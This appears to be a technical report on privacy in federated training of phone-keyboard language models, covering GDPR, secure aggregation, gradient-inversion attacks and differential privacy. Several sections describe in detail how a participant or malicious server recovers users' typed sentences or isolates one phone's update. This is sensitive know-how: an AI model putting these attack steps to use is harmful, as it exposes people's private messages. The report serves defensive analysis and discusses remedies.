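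- A personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it, so no separate analysis of the comments' content, purpose or effect was needed.
- Coded data is not always personal data for everyone. If Deloitte could not identify the authors, the comments might not have been personal data for Deloitte.
- The agency still had to tell people that it would pass on their comments, because that duty depends on what the agency itself could identify when it collected them.

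The court sent the case back to a lower court, so it did not settle whether Deloitte could have identified anyone. Its reasoning seems to fit typed messages closely, since many of them express opinions. The reasoning also suggests that a keyboard company collects personal data if it can identify the sender when an upload arrives, even if it deletes the network address soon afterwards. Hiring another firm to add up the updates would not change this, because according to the EDPB's draft, data that is personal for a company is also personal for a firm that processes it on the company's behalf.

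### Whether an update is personal data

No court ruling or guideline described here says outright whether a model update is personal data. The most direct discussion is in the *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, which the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that oversees EU institutions, wrote with Spain's data protection agency. The report says that whoever is responsible for the training should assess case by case whether anyone could extract information about an individual from what the participants exchange, and that the exchange needs safeguards if someone could. It adds that reconstructing the original data will be difficult and in most cases may not be possible. The report notes that it is not a statement of the supervisor's policy.

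That last judgement is too reassuring about text. It may well be true of complete messages from a phone that trains on hundreds of them, but the Gboard attack had already recovered most of the words three years earlier, and the law does not protect only complete sentences. In Britain, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) tells organisations to assess what an attacker could learn from gradients, from a single participant's update and from changes in the model over time.

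The EDPB's draft gives three tests to help determine whether data is personal. Data fails the first if it contains a record that is unique to one person. Updates almost always fail this test, because no two phones are likely to send the same one. Data fails the second if someone could link it to other records about the same person, and the third if someone could infer something specific and meaningful about that person from it. Failing a test does not by itself make the data personal, but the company must then examine whether someone could single out the individual. For a plain update, the attacks in the last section are strong evidence that someone could, at least when the text includes something distinctive.

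A total contains no individual records, so the main question is what someone could infer from it. In the draft's example, a company pays its six engineers €550,000 in all. If another document shows that five of them earn €480,000 together, the sixth earns €70,000. The draft also says that a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. So a total over 500 phones could be personal data if a rare word identifies just one of their users.

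However, an attacker has to know which guesses are right. In one of the draft's examples, someone infers several salaries and gets one employee's right, but cannot tell which one is correct. The draft does not count this as identification. By that standard, a word that the sign test proves someone typed is stronger evidence against anonymity than a plausible sentence that may be wrong. To decide whether an inference depends on a person's data, the draft suggests checking whether it would still work without that data, which is close to the idea behind differential privacy.

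The finished model has to meet a similar standard. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB (2024) said that authorities should not assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and should decide case by case. For a model to be anonymous, it must be very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from it, and very unlikely that it would reveal such data in response to queries, whether or not anyone intended it. Removing account numbers from the uploads does not help with either risk, because both depend on the text that the model learned.

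### Proposed changes to the law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under this proposal, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, data would not necessarily have been personal just because it could be used to identify someone. The data protection authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

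In federated learning, the change might have made it easier for a company that deletes identifiers to argue that the updates it kept were not personal data for it, even if someone else could match them to users.

In October 2026 member state governments rejected the new definition. Their negotiating position keeps the existing one and adds wording on pseudonymisation, White reports. Talks on the final law can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which it had not done by 22 October. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a campaign website. The EDPB's guidelines are also still drafts, on which it accepted comments until 30 October 2026.

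## Secure aggregation and what a total still reveals

Adding updates together protects people only if nobody looks at the separate updates first. Under secure aggregation, the phones mask their updates so that the server can work out only the total. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) designed the protocol that much of the later work builds on, in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. They had phone keyboards in mind, and wanted a server to learn that somebody in the cohort had written a given word, but not who.

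### Masks that cancel

Suppose three phones, belonging to Ana, Ben and Cal, hold the numbers 7, 12 and 5, and the server should learn only their sum, 24. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, called a mask, which the server does not know. One phone adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it. Ana and Ben share the mask 31, Ana and Cal share 58, and Ben and Cal share 45. All the arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock wraps around at 12, so 124 becomes 24 and −98 becomes 2. This is arithmetic modulo M, where M is 100.

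| Phone | Its number | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | + 31 + 58 | 96 |
| Ben | 12 | − 31 + 45 | 26 |
| Cal | 5 | − 58 − 45 | 2 |

The server adds 96, 26 and 2 to get 124, which wraps around to 24. Each mask was added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel, leaving the true total.

Without the wraparound, a mask would hide a number only partly. If masks ran from 0 to 99 and Ana sent 7 + 99 + 99 = 205, the server would know that her number was at least 7. With the wraparound, each of the 100 possible results is equally likely whatever her number is, so the server learns nothing about the 7 from the 96.

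M has to be larger than the biggest possible total, or the total would wrap around. A real update is a long list of numbers, which the phone converts to whole numbers and masks one by one. If 1,024 phones each send 16-bit numbers, the total can need 26 bits, so each phone has to send 26 bits per weight instead of 16. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that, including the extra messages for setting up the masks, a phone with about a million weights sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

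The phones cannot contact each other directly, so they agree on masks through the server, using Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Each phone makes a private key and a matching public key, and the server passes the public keys around. Ana's phone combines her private key with Ben's public key, Ben's phone combines his private key with her public key, and both arrive at the same secret. The server sees only the public keys, so it cannot compute the secret. Both phones then feed this short secret into the same random number generator, which produces a separate mask for each of the model's weights.

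### When a phone drops out

Phones often lose their connection partway through a round. If Ben's phone drops out after the masks are set, the server has only the masked numbers 96 and 2, which add up to 98, while the true total for Ana and Cal is 12. The sum still includes the masks they share with Ben, because nobody has sent the numbers that would cancel them.

The protocol prepares for this by having every phone split its private key into shares and give one to each of the others, encrypted so that the server cannot read them while passing them on. Any two of the three shares might be enough to rebuild the key, while one share alone reveals nothing. Suppose Ben's secret is 8. His phone draws a straight line that starts at height 8 and climbs by a random amount, say 5, at each step. The shares are the line's heights at steps 1, 2 and 3, which are 13, 18 and 23. Anyone with two of them can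 draw the line and see where it starts. Someone with only the 13 can draw a line through it from any starting height. When more shares are needed, the phone uses a curve instead. The arithmetic again wraps around, this time at a large prime number.

When Ben disappears, the server requests the remaining phones' shares of his key, rebuilds the key, and recomputes the masks 31 and 45. It subtracts 31 from 98 and adds 45, which gives 112, or 12 after wrapping around.

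This repair can expose Ben's data if his phone was only slow. If his 26 arrives after the server has rebuilt his key, the server can remove both masks and recover his private number, 26 + 31 − 45 = 12. A dishonest server could do the same by pretending that his message never came.

Each phone therefore adds one more mask, which no other phone knows, and gives the others shares of that too. Suppose Ben's is 17, so he sends 43 instead of 26. The server then asks the other phones for shares of a phone's private key if that phone dropped out, or of its private mask if its number arrived. They never give both for the same phone. If the server rebuilds Ben's key and then receives his 43, it can remove the other masks, but that leaves 29, which is his 12 plus the private mask of 17 that the server does not have.

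The server takes much longer when phones drop out, because it has to recompute the masks between each missing phone and every remaining one. In the 2017 prototype, with 500 phones and 100,000 weights, the server needed 2 seconds when no phones dropped out, 62 seconds when 10% did, and 143 seconds when 30% did.

### What the proof covers and who vouches for the phones

Bonawitz and colleagues prove their result by simulation. They show that everything an honest-but-curious server sees during the protocol, even if it pools its knowledge with some of the phones, could have been generated by someone who knew only the total and those phones' own numbers. The messages therefore reveal nothing more about the other phones' numbers. The proof assumes that Diffie–Hellman secrets are hard to compute from public keys, that the random number generator and the encryption are sound, and that fewer phones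 collude with the server than the number of shares needed to rebuild a secret.

A malicious server might tell half the phones that Ben has dropped out and the other half that his number arrived, then collect both kinds of share. To prevent this, a version of the protocol with one more exchange has every phone sign the list of phones whose numbers arrived. No phone sends shares until it has seen a threshold number of signatures on the same list. If the threshold is more than half the phones, two conflicting lists cannot both reach it, because an honest phone signs only one. Phones that collude with the server would sign both, so the threshold has to rise with the number of colluding phones. For a cohort of 500, a threshold of 251 is enough against a server acting alone. A threshold of 334 still works if up to 166 phones collude, and the total then contains numbers from at least 168 honest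 phones.

This protection depends on the other phones being real. The server passes on every message, so it could invent 499 phones and put Ana in a cohort with them, which is known as a Sybil attack. It would then know every mask she used and hold every share of her secrets. Bonawitz and colleagues rule this out by assuming a public registry in which each phone lists a signing key, so phones can recognise messages from real members of the cohort. Without the registry, they write, the server has to be honest when it first distributes the public keys.

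They do not say who would run such a registry for a phone keyboard. If the company that runs the server also runs the registry, users have to trust it not to invent phones, which is close to trusting it not to look at their updates. Gboard phones send a token that shows Google they are genuine, but it gives the other phones in the cohort no such proof. Even an independent registry could not stop a company from registering thousands of its own real phones, although the company would need to control a large share of the cohort for this to help.

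### One message instead of several

The 2017 protocol takes four exchanges between phone and server, or five with protection against a malicious server, and phones have to stay online throughout. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024; published at CRYPTO 2025) lets a phone send a single message and disconnect.

Gascón and Raykova describe a protocol of this one-message kind that Google is introducing to collect statistics about Android's on-device safety features, not to train language models. Each phone encrypts its number so that the server can add the encrypted numbers together, and the keys add up along with them. In a much simplified version, Ana, Ben and Cal pick the keys 20, 64 and 83 and send 27, 76 and 88. Modulo 100, the messages add up to 91 and the keys to 67, so the total is 91 − 67 = 24. The server needs only the sum of the keys to read the total, and the protocol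 never gives it any one phone's key. Small committees of phones hold the information that unlocks the total, and no committee member holds a whole key. Google also runs the protocol inside protected server hardware, so an attacker would have to defeat both the cryptography and the hardware.

Willow has another committee, which checks that the server added everything up correctly. Its members need no private information, but their work grows in proportion to the number of phones. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of that work with a short mathematical proof, which for 8 million phones takes up less than 60 kilobytes and can be checked in under a second. The paper also identifies a gap in the original argument for Willow's security, which had not ruled out an attacker who submits an encrypted number related to someone else's without knowing what that number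 is. For example, an attacker who could submit many copies of Ana's message would make her number stand out in the total. The paper fixes this by setting a stricter requirement on the proof that each phone attaches to its message.

### Recovering sentences from an average

Secure aggregation does not limit what the total reveals. The server sees the total, and any participant can work out the average gradient by comparing the model before and after a round. In November 2026, Shrikanth and colleagues showed that a single participant who follows the protocol can use this average to recover other participants' sentences word for word.

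The attacker first removes their own contribution, which with five participants leaves the average of the other four. The attacker then uses this average to list the words in the other participants' text, and arranges them into candidate sentences using the link between a word's output row and the text that came before it.

Most candidates are wrong, so the attacker tests each one by computing the gradient it would produce. If a participant trained on "meet me outside the station tonight", the average must contain that gradient at the same strength for every word. If the attacker finds the parts for "meet", "outside" and "station" at a strength of 0.25 each, the sentence is very probably real. If the strengths are 0.25, 0.07 and 0.6, it is a mixture of other people's sentences. Words that also occur elsewhere in the cohort's text give distorted strengths, so the attack requires at least three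 words that agree, including one near the end to avoid accepting half a sentence.

After each pass, the attacker subtracts the confirmed sentences, which makes fainter ones easier to find. In one test with 128 film-review sentences, the attacker found 51 on the first pass and had found 100 after eight passes.

Shrikanth and colleagues ran the attack on film reviews, Enron emails and medical articles. They report that it recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from totals with up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension. That percentage probably comes from GPT-J-6B, because 1,024 sentences of 16 tokens come to 16,384 tokens, four times its hidden dimension of 4,096, and 821 of 1,024 sentences is 80.2%. The other rows below are for Pythia-160M, whose hidden dimension is 768. The ratio of tokens to hidden dimension assumes that every sentence has the maximum length, so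 the true ratio may be lower.

| Text | Sentences in the total | Tokens per hidden dimension | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, up to 48 tokens | 32 | 2 | 100% |
| Emails, 16 tokens | 128 | 2.7 | 96% |
| Medical articles, 16 tokens | 128 | 2.7 | 91% |
| Film reviews, 16 tokens | 128 | 2.7 | 78% |
| Film reviews, 8 tokens | 512 | 5.3 | 41% to 43% |
| All three, 16 tokens | 512 | 10.7 | 8% to 15% |
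| Largest total, 16 tokens | 4,096 | 85 | Near zero |

The total revealed almost the same amount whether the 512 short film-review sentences came from many participants with a few each or from four participants with many each. How much it reveals depends on how much text it contains. This is a problem for small groups of organisations, since adding a fourth hospital to a group of three hides little if each one trains on small batches.

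The attack recovers the sentences but doesn't reveal who wrote them. Sometimes the text itself identifies the writer, as with the names and phone numbers in the recovered Enron emails.

Shrikanth and colleagues compare their results with *DAGER* and two other attacks, none of which recovered a single sentence exactly in any test. Counting only exact matches makes the older attacks look weaker than they are. DAGER cannot recover the last word of a sentence, because the model never reads that word as input, so it is scored as failing even when it recovers every other word.

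The attack works best on models such as Pythia and GPT-J, in which each block's attention and feed-forward layers process the same input in parallel. The first feed-forward layer's output for a word then depends only on that word, so the attacker can recompute it for the whole vocabulary. Most language models run the two layers one after the other. On GPT-2, which does this, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences across all the tests, of which 38 were right, and found nothing in totals of 8,192 tokens. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32 short sentences. The reported precision of 100% also does not hold for longer texts. At 64 tokens per sentence, 80% of the accepted sentences were right, and at 96 tokens about two-thirds were.

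Capping the size of the gradients did not help. The attack still recovered 100 of 128 sentences, presumably because a cap shrinks all parts of a gradient by the same factor and the attacker estimates the strength anyway. Adding noise reduced recovery to zero at every level tested. Slight noise also defeated DAGER but not TIGER, so a more noise-tolerant version of this attack may do better. The noise levels had no formal privacy guarantee.

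Recovery also fell to zero when the server ran the average through FedAdam, a common optimiser, before updating the model. In the first round, FedAdam keeps little more than the sign of each number in the average. This hides the average from the participants but not from the server, which has it before the optimiser runs.

*SOMP* studies the same problem from the server's side. It looks at one participant's average gradient over a batch of up to 128 texts, but for a single training step, an average over 16 texts looks the same whether they come from one person or from 16. The attack collects likely words, builds candidate sentences, and computes the gradient of each. It then picks the candidate that explains the most of the total, subtracts its share, and repeats until it has as many sentences as the batch has texts.

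The tests used film reviews cut off at 512 tokens and measured overlap (ROUGE-L) instead of exact recovery. On GPT-J-6B, SOMP scored 89% for 4 reviews, 74% for 8 and 76% for 16, while DAGER scored 58%, 39% and 32%. When texts are mixed, DAGER tends to merge them. In one example it ended the sentence "This sequel is quite lack of choreography" with "lack of money", while SOMP got it right. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered nothing exactly with SOMP in their own tests, although they had to write the program themselves from its published description. The two results are compatible, because a review with one wrong word in ten scores high on overlap but is not an exact recovery.

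### Checking for a particular word or sentence

An attacker who already suspects something about the training data can test the suspicion without fully reconstructing the data. Membership inference tests whether a particular text or image was included, and property inference tests whether the data has some characteristic, such as mentioning an illness.

The sign test on output biases is the simplest test for single words, but summing gradients over many phones weakens it. The person who typed "biopsy" twice when the model's expected count was 0.01 had a gradient of −1.99. If the expected count is 0.01 on each of 500 phones, it is 5 in total, and if nobody else typed the word, the summed gradient is 5 − 2 = +3. The sign then no longer reveals that anyone typed the word, and an attacker would have to know the expected count very accurately to detect that someone had.

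If a word's expected count is only 0.0001 per phone, the expected total for 500 phones is 0.05, and subtracting the same person's two uses gives −1.95. So a single person's word stays visible in the total when its expected count across the cohort is less than about one. Larger cohorts protect more words, but the rarest words need the largest cohorts.

A similar test is possible for whole sentences. To check whether a cohort trained on a specific sentence, someone could skip the search in the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues and apply only its checking step, which requires just the sentence and the total. They did not test the step for this purpose.

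A malicious server can also build a detector into the model. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) did this for images in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*. Many neural networks contain units that output zero unless their input is positive. While a unit outputs zero, the weights feeding it have a gradient of exactly zero. Pasquini and colleagues trained one such unit to switch on only for a chosen picture. Two of the model's weights then have a non-zero gradient if the picture is in the batch and a zero gradient otherwise.

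The detector never missed the picture when it was in the batch. It sometimes gave false positives on similar pictures, more often in large batches. Overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images, and above 96% in the worst case. The experiments did not include text, though the method does not depend on images. If all participants receive the same altered model, secure aggregation still offers some protection, because the total shows only that somebody in the cohort has the picture.

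### How much a larger cohort helps

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, put a mathematical limit on what a total reveals about one participant. They measure it as mutual information, which is how much uncertainty about the participant's update disappears, on average, for someone who sees the total. For one round with a single training step, their bound has the form

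leakage ≤ (d/2) × ln(N / (N − 1)) + C × d / ((N − 1) × B)

N is the number of participants and B is the number of examples each one trains on. C is a constant, and d is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, which is at most the number of weights.

The first part covers gradients that follow a bell curve. In that case, only the sum of the other N − 1 gradients hides one participant's gradient. Adding that gradient makes the sum slightly more spread out, and the leakage is the difference in spread. For each direction, it comes to about 0.053 with ten participants, 0.001 with 500, and 0.00008 with 6,500. The second part corrects for gradients that do not follow a bell curve, and it also shrinks as the cohort or the batches grow.

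These numbers must be multiplied by d. If a model's gradients vary in a million directions, the first part alone allows a leak of up to 77 nats, or 111 bits, about one participant in a cohort of 6,500. A ten-digit phone number takes 33 bits. The actual leak may be smaller, but an upper limit this high cannot rule out the leak of a phone number.

The assumptions also fit text poorly. Elkordy and colleagues assume that all participants' data come from the same distribution, but the people most at risk are those who write things that nobody else writes. Mutual information is an average, so it can be low while one unusual person is badly exposed. With 20 participants, the estimated leakage in their experiments on small images dropped below 5% of the information in a batch. It rose with the number of training rounds.

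Google has trained some Gboard models with 6,500 phones per round, a much larger cohort than any in the text experiments. Nobody has published the ratio of tokens to hidden dimension for such a round, so this is a rough estimate. If each phone trained on about 1,600 words, like the average phone in 2018, a round would cover about 10.4 million words. Gboard's 2018 model represented each word with 96 numbers, which would make about 108,000 words per dimension. Even for a model as wide as GPT-J, the ratio would be about 2,500. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues recovered almost nothing at a ratio of 85.

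At that size, an attacker would have very little chance of recovering ordinary messages with this method, but that does not prove the messages are safe. The ratio describes the reach of one kind of attack, and later attacks have already extended that reach once. We can also learn little from it about a word or phrase that only one person in the cohort typed. And it applies only if the server really sees a total over 6,500 phones.

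### A server that sends different models

The proof for secure aggregation treats each phone's number as given, but a malicious server can influence that number through the model it sends. Pasquini and colleagues exploit this by sending different models to different participants in the same round, a technique they call model inconsistency.

A server can isolate Ana's update by sending her the real model and sending everyone else a model whose units are all stuck at zero. That model's gradients are all zero, so the other phones contribute nothing, and the total of 7, 0 and 0 is Ana's 7. The masks still cancel and the server still learns only the total, but the total is her update. This works however many other phones take part. If phones take many steps and send back whole models, the others return the broken model unchanged, and the server subtracts their copies from the total.

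The trick zeroes every update on the other phones except those to the last layer's biases, because no unit that can get stuck comes after them. In a next-word model, the updates to these biases reveal which words people typed, but the server would still see them only mixed over the whole cohort. The update to the output weights is multiplied by the hidden state, which would be zero on all the other phones, so Ana's would come through alone. It too depends on the words she typed. Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack only on images, which they rebuilt from the isolated update.

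The other phones could notice the attack, since ordinary training almost never produces an update made up entirely of zeros, but Ana's phone could not, because it received a normal model. The server can make the attack far harder to notice by giving Ana's phone the detector and silencing only the detector's two weights on the other phones. Those phones otherwise train normally, and a couple of zeros among millions of weights are not unusual. The total then shows whether Ana has the picture.

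Pasquini and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation adds no protection against a malicious server. That is right for a system in which phones accept whatever model they receive. It does not apply to an honest-but-curious server, which sends everybody the same model. They discuss several remedies:

- Phones could refuse to continue when their update is entirely zero. Too few phones would then remain to unmask the total. This stops the crude version of the attack but not the detector.
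- Phones could sign a fingerprint of the model they received and compare it with everyone else's before sending anything. This takes an extra exchange through the server.
- Phones could compute each mask from both the shared secret and the model. If Ana and Ben receive the same model, both get 31 and the masks cancel. If Ben's model is different, he might get 74, and the server is left with a meaningless total. This needs no extra exchange.

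The last two depend on the registry of real phones, since a server that can invent phones can also invent their signatures and masks. They are also hard to use when phones work at their own pace, because the server then normally combines updates computed from different versions of the model.

None of these remedies stops a server from sending the same harmful model to every participant. Shi and colleagues did this with their adapter trap and recovered passages from the sum of the participants' updates. Comparing fingerprints would show only that all the phones had received the same model.

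A server could also compare totals from different rounds. If it had one total for Ana, Ben and Cal and another for Ana and Cal, both computed from the same model and the same text, the difference would be Ben's update. Pasquini and colleagues describe earlier work by Lam and colleagues that does this on a larger scale, using records of who took part in which round. The attack requires participants to train on the same data in repeated rounds, but a phone usually takes part only once. Hospitals that join every round with the same patient records come much closer to meeting these conditions.

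## Differential privacy: what is guaranteed and to whom

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but it doesn't limit what their total reveals, and the finished model is built from those totals. Differentially private training adds random noise, and a proof bounds how much the result can depend on any one person's data. The bound holds whatever else an attacker knows and whatever method they use, including methods not yet invented.

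### How far an observer's odds can move

Suppose someone examines a finished keyboard model and wonders whether Ana's phone helped to train it. Training is partly random, so the same model could have come out with her data or without it, though perhaps not with equal probability. An algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible outcomes,

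P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give this as the usual definition for machine learning. Leave δ aside for a moment. If ε is 1, no outcome can be more than 2.7 times as likely with Ana's data as without it, or the other way round. That ratio is exactly what an observer uses to revise an opinion:

odds after seeing the model = odds before × P(this model, with Ana's data) / P(this model, without it)

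An observer's odds that Ana took part can change by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 1, an observer who began at even odds could reach at most 2.7 to 1, or 73%. If ε is 0, the observer learns nothing, but the model can't learn anything from anyone's data either.

The δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails. The definition even permits an algorithm that publishes each person's text outright with probability δ. With 10 million people and a δ of 0.00001, such an algorithm would expose about 100 of them. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend a δ much smaller than one divided by the number of people, and Google uses 10⁻¹⁰ for its keyboard models. The bell-curve noise common in machine learning does not fail this way, and when its odds exceed the limit, they usually do so only slightly.

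The definition compares a model trained with Ana's data to one trained without it, not to a world with no model. If the model shows that people in her region call a sandwich a "piece", an observer may guess that Ana does too. Differential privacy does not prevent that guess, because the model would have shown the same thing without her data.

### A round of training with noise

The phones train as in ordinary federated averaging, and each ends up with an update Δ. Ponomareva and colleagues set out what changes after that:

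1. The phone measures the length of its update, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its numbers. If the length is more than a cap C, the phone shrinks the whole update until its length is C. This is called clipping.
2. The server adds up the clipped updates.
3. To the sum for each weight, the server adds a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation z × C. The number z is the noise multiplier.
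4. The server divides by the number of phones and applies the result to the model.

An update of (3, 4) has length 5, so a cap of 1 shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays unchanged. Without the cap, one phone with very strange text could move the total by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would hide its contribution. Clipping reduces accuracy somewhat, probably most for people whose writing the model predicts badly, since their updates tend to be the longest.

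*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a British English model trained with a cap of 5, a noise multiplier of 7 and 6,500 phones per round. The noise added to each weight's total has a standard deviation of 5 × 7 = 35. If all 6,500 phones push a weight up by 0.1, the total moves by 650 and the noise hardly matters. If only Ana's phone does, the total moves by 0.1, which is too little to detect against the noise.

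Google states these guarantees in a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which Bun and Steinke (2016) introduced in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*. It has a single number, ρ, and smaller is stronger. For bell-curve noise,

ρ = (cap)² / (2 × (standard deviation of the noise)²) = 1 / (2z²)

With z at 7, a participating phone's privacy loss in one round is a ρ of 1/98, or about 0.01. These losses add up across rounds, so a phone that took part in 2,000 rounds, each with fresh noise, would have a ρ of about 20, which offers effectively no protection.

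### Why the server cannot pick phones at random

Random sampling is the usual way to reduce the noise needed for a given guarantee. If the server secretly picks each round's cohort uniformly at random, an observer cannot tell which rounds included Ana's phone, and that uncertainty protects her. The noise needed then shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of the data picked each round, according to *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021).

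Phones check in on their own when they meet the conditions for training, and far more do so at some hours than at others. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, give the example of a round that needs 1,000 phones when only 1,000 are available. The server can take them all, with no randomness in the selection, or pause training until more check in. Google's researchers had devised a scheme in which phones check in at random times, but it would have required complex changes to the production system, and its benefit also depended on having many phones available.

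Training in data centres has a milder form of the problem. Ponomareva and colleagues complain that researchers commonly shuffle their data once, train on it in order, and report the stronger guarantee that applies only to true random sampling.

### Noise that partly cancels

Kairouz and colleagues avoided sampling with an algorithm called differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader (DP-FTRL). Apart from the step size, the model after 1,000 rounds is the starting model plus the sum of 1,000 updates, so the noise in the running total matters rather than the noise in any single round. The server can therefore add noise in one round and subtract some of it later.

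A two-round example shows the gain and the price. Call the amount of noise that one round would need on its own 1. With separate noise in each round, the running total after two rounds has noise of √2, or 1.41. Now suppose the server adds z₁ in the first round and z₂ − ½z₁ in the second. The running total contains only ½z₁ + z₂. But an observer who sees both noisy updates can add half of the first to the second, which removes z₁ altogether and leaves

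second update + half of the first update + z₂

The contribution of a phone from the first round therefore appears again at half strength. To make up for that, the server must draw both random numbers from a bell curve 1.12 times as wide. The noise in the running total is then 1.12 after one round, which is worse than before, and 1.25 after two, which is better.

Over many rounds the gain is much larger. The original DP-FTRL groups the rounds into blocks of one, two, four, eight and so on, and adds separate noise to each block's sum. After seven rounds, the running total is the sum of blocks 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so it contains three pieces of noise instead of seven. After the eighth, the server replaces all three with the single piece for block 1–8. In a run of 1,024 rounds, each round belongs to 11 blocks, so for the same ρ the noise must be √11, or 3.3, times larger. But the total after 1,000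 rounds needs only six blocks, which gives noise of 3.3 × √6, or about 8. Adding separate noise in each round would give √1,000, or about 32.

*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) treats the blocks as one choice among many. Any table of coefficients that sets how much of each earlier noise draw to add or subtract in each round gives a valid scheme, provided the server increases the noise to match. Engineers can search for the best table by computer. Google's later keyboard models use schemes of this kind.

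Kairouz and colleagues show that the proof holds even if an adversary picks the order in which phones turn up. It also covers an observer who collects every intermediate model, so it covers all the phones that receive partly trained models during the run. On standard test data, DP-FTRL did better than separate noise without sampling at every level of privacy, but it did better than separate noise with true random sampling only when the guarantee was fairly weak.

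### Limits on how often a phone takes part

The example of 1,024 rounds assumed that each phone takes part once. If Ana's phone contributes twice and both updates fall in the same block, they can shift that block's sum by 2C instead of C. That block then adds four times as much to ρ, because ρ grows with the square of the shift. The first published version of DP-FTRL did not account for this. Kairouz and colleagues later issued a correction, which raised the ε above which their method beat random sampling for long training runs.

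Google therefore limits how many rounds each phone can join and sets a minimum number of rounds between one turn and the next. A timer on the phone enforces the gap by stopping it from checking in again for one or more days. This needs no coordination, since each phone only has to store the time it last took part.

The number of available phones limits the gap between a phone's contributions. Xu and colleagues calculate that with a million phones and 6,500 per round, every phone has taken part after about 153 rounds. A run of 3,000 rounds would therefore use each phone about 20 times. As a result, models for languages with few typists tend to have weaker privacy guarantees, or perform worse, than models for English or Brazilian Portuguese.

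Somebody who tampers with their phone so that it ignores the timer loses their own guarantee but does not harm anyone else's.

### From rho to epsilon

Most people quote ε, so it helps to be able to convert. Bun and Steinke start from the privacy loss, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio in the odds formula above. With bell-curve noise, the loss itself follows a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. They show that the probability of a loss greater than ρ + λ is at most e^(−λ²/4ρ). Setting that probability equal to δ and solving for λ gives

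ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

For ρ = 0.215 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) = 0.215 + 2√(0.215 × 23.03), or about 4.7. The odds can therefore change by a factor of at most about 106, apart from the failure probability δ.

Several Gboard models have a ρ of 0.89, for which the formula gives an ε of 9.9 and a factor of about 21,000. Xu and colleagues report an ε of 9.01 for the same models, a factor of about 8,200, because they used a more exact calculation.

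An ε also means little without its δ. The weakest guarantee Google has published for a next-word model, a ρ of 1.86, corresponds to an ε of 13.69 at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, a catalogue by the privacy researcher Ted, puts the highest ε for Gboard at 10.61, but at a δ of 10⁻⁵.

### What the bound rules out

Suppose Ana typed a random six-digit code and nobody else did. Someone who has only a model trained without her data has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. If the model did train on her data, the chance is at most e^ε in a million, plus δ. That limit is about 1 in 9,000 at an ε of 4.7 and about 1 in 120 at 9.01. Even at the higher ε, an attacker could not be confident of the code, but could do thousands of times better than chance.

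The guarantee rules out very little when the attacker's question is yes-or-no, such as whether Ana took part. If the attacker starts at even odds, an ε of 4.7 allows them to become 99% sure, and an ε of 9.01 allows 99.99%.

That reading is too pessimistic, because a single pair of ε and δ describes only the extreme end of what bell-curve noise allows. Pillutla and colleagues use a fuller description, in which telling whether Ana took part is no easier than telling which of two bell curves a single number was drawn from. The curves have standard deviation 1 and their centres are μ = √(2ρ) apart, so ρ sets an upper limit on how well anyone can guess. The table gives the upper limits calculated both ways.

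| | ρ = 0.215 | ρ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-million guess, from ε | 1 in 9,400 | 1 in 120 |
| One-in-a-million guess, from the two curves | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Even-odds guess that Ana took part, from ε | 99% | 99.99% |
| Even-odds guess that Ana took part, from the two curves | 63% | 75% |

The lower figures are as rigorous as the higher ones if the noise is Gaussian. They also show that differential privacy protects a random code much better than it hides the answer to a yes-or-no question.

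Google's definition of "differ in one person's data" compares a model trained on Ana's text with one trained when her phone sent only zeros. But someone who knows she took part, and wants to find out whether she typed "pregnant" or "promoted", is comparing two real updates, which can be up to 2C apart. The two curves can then be twice as far apart, and a guess that starts at even odds can be right up to 74% of the time at a ρ of 0.215 and 91% at 0.89. Some organisations, including the US Census Bureau, use a stricter definition, which allows one person's data to be replaced with any other data. Ponomareva and colleagues regard the same ε as roughly twice as strong under that definition, so ε values from the two are not directly comparable.

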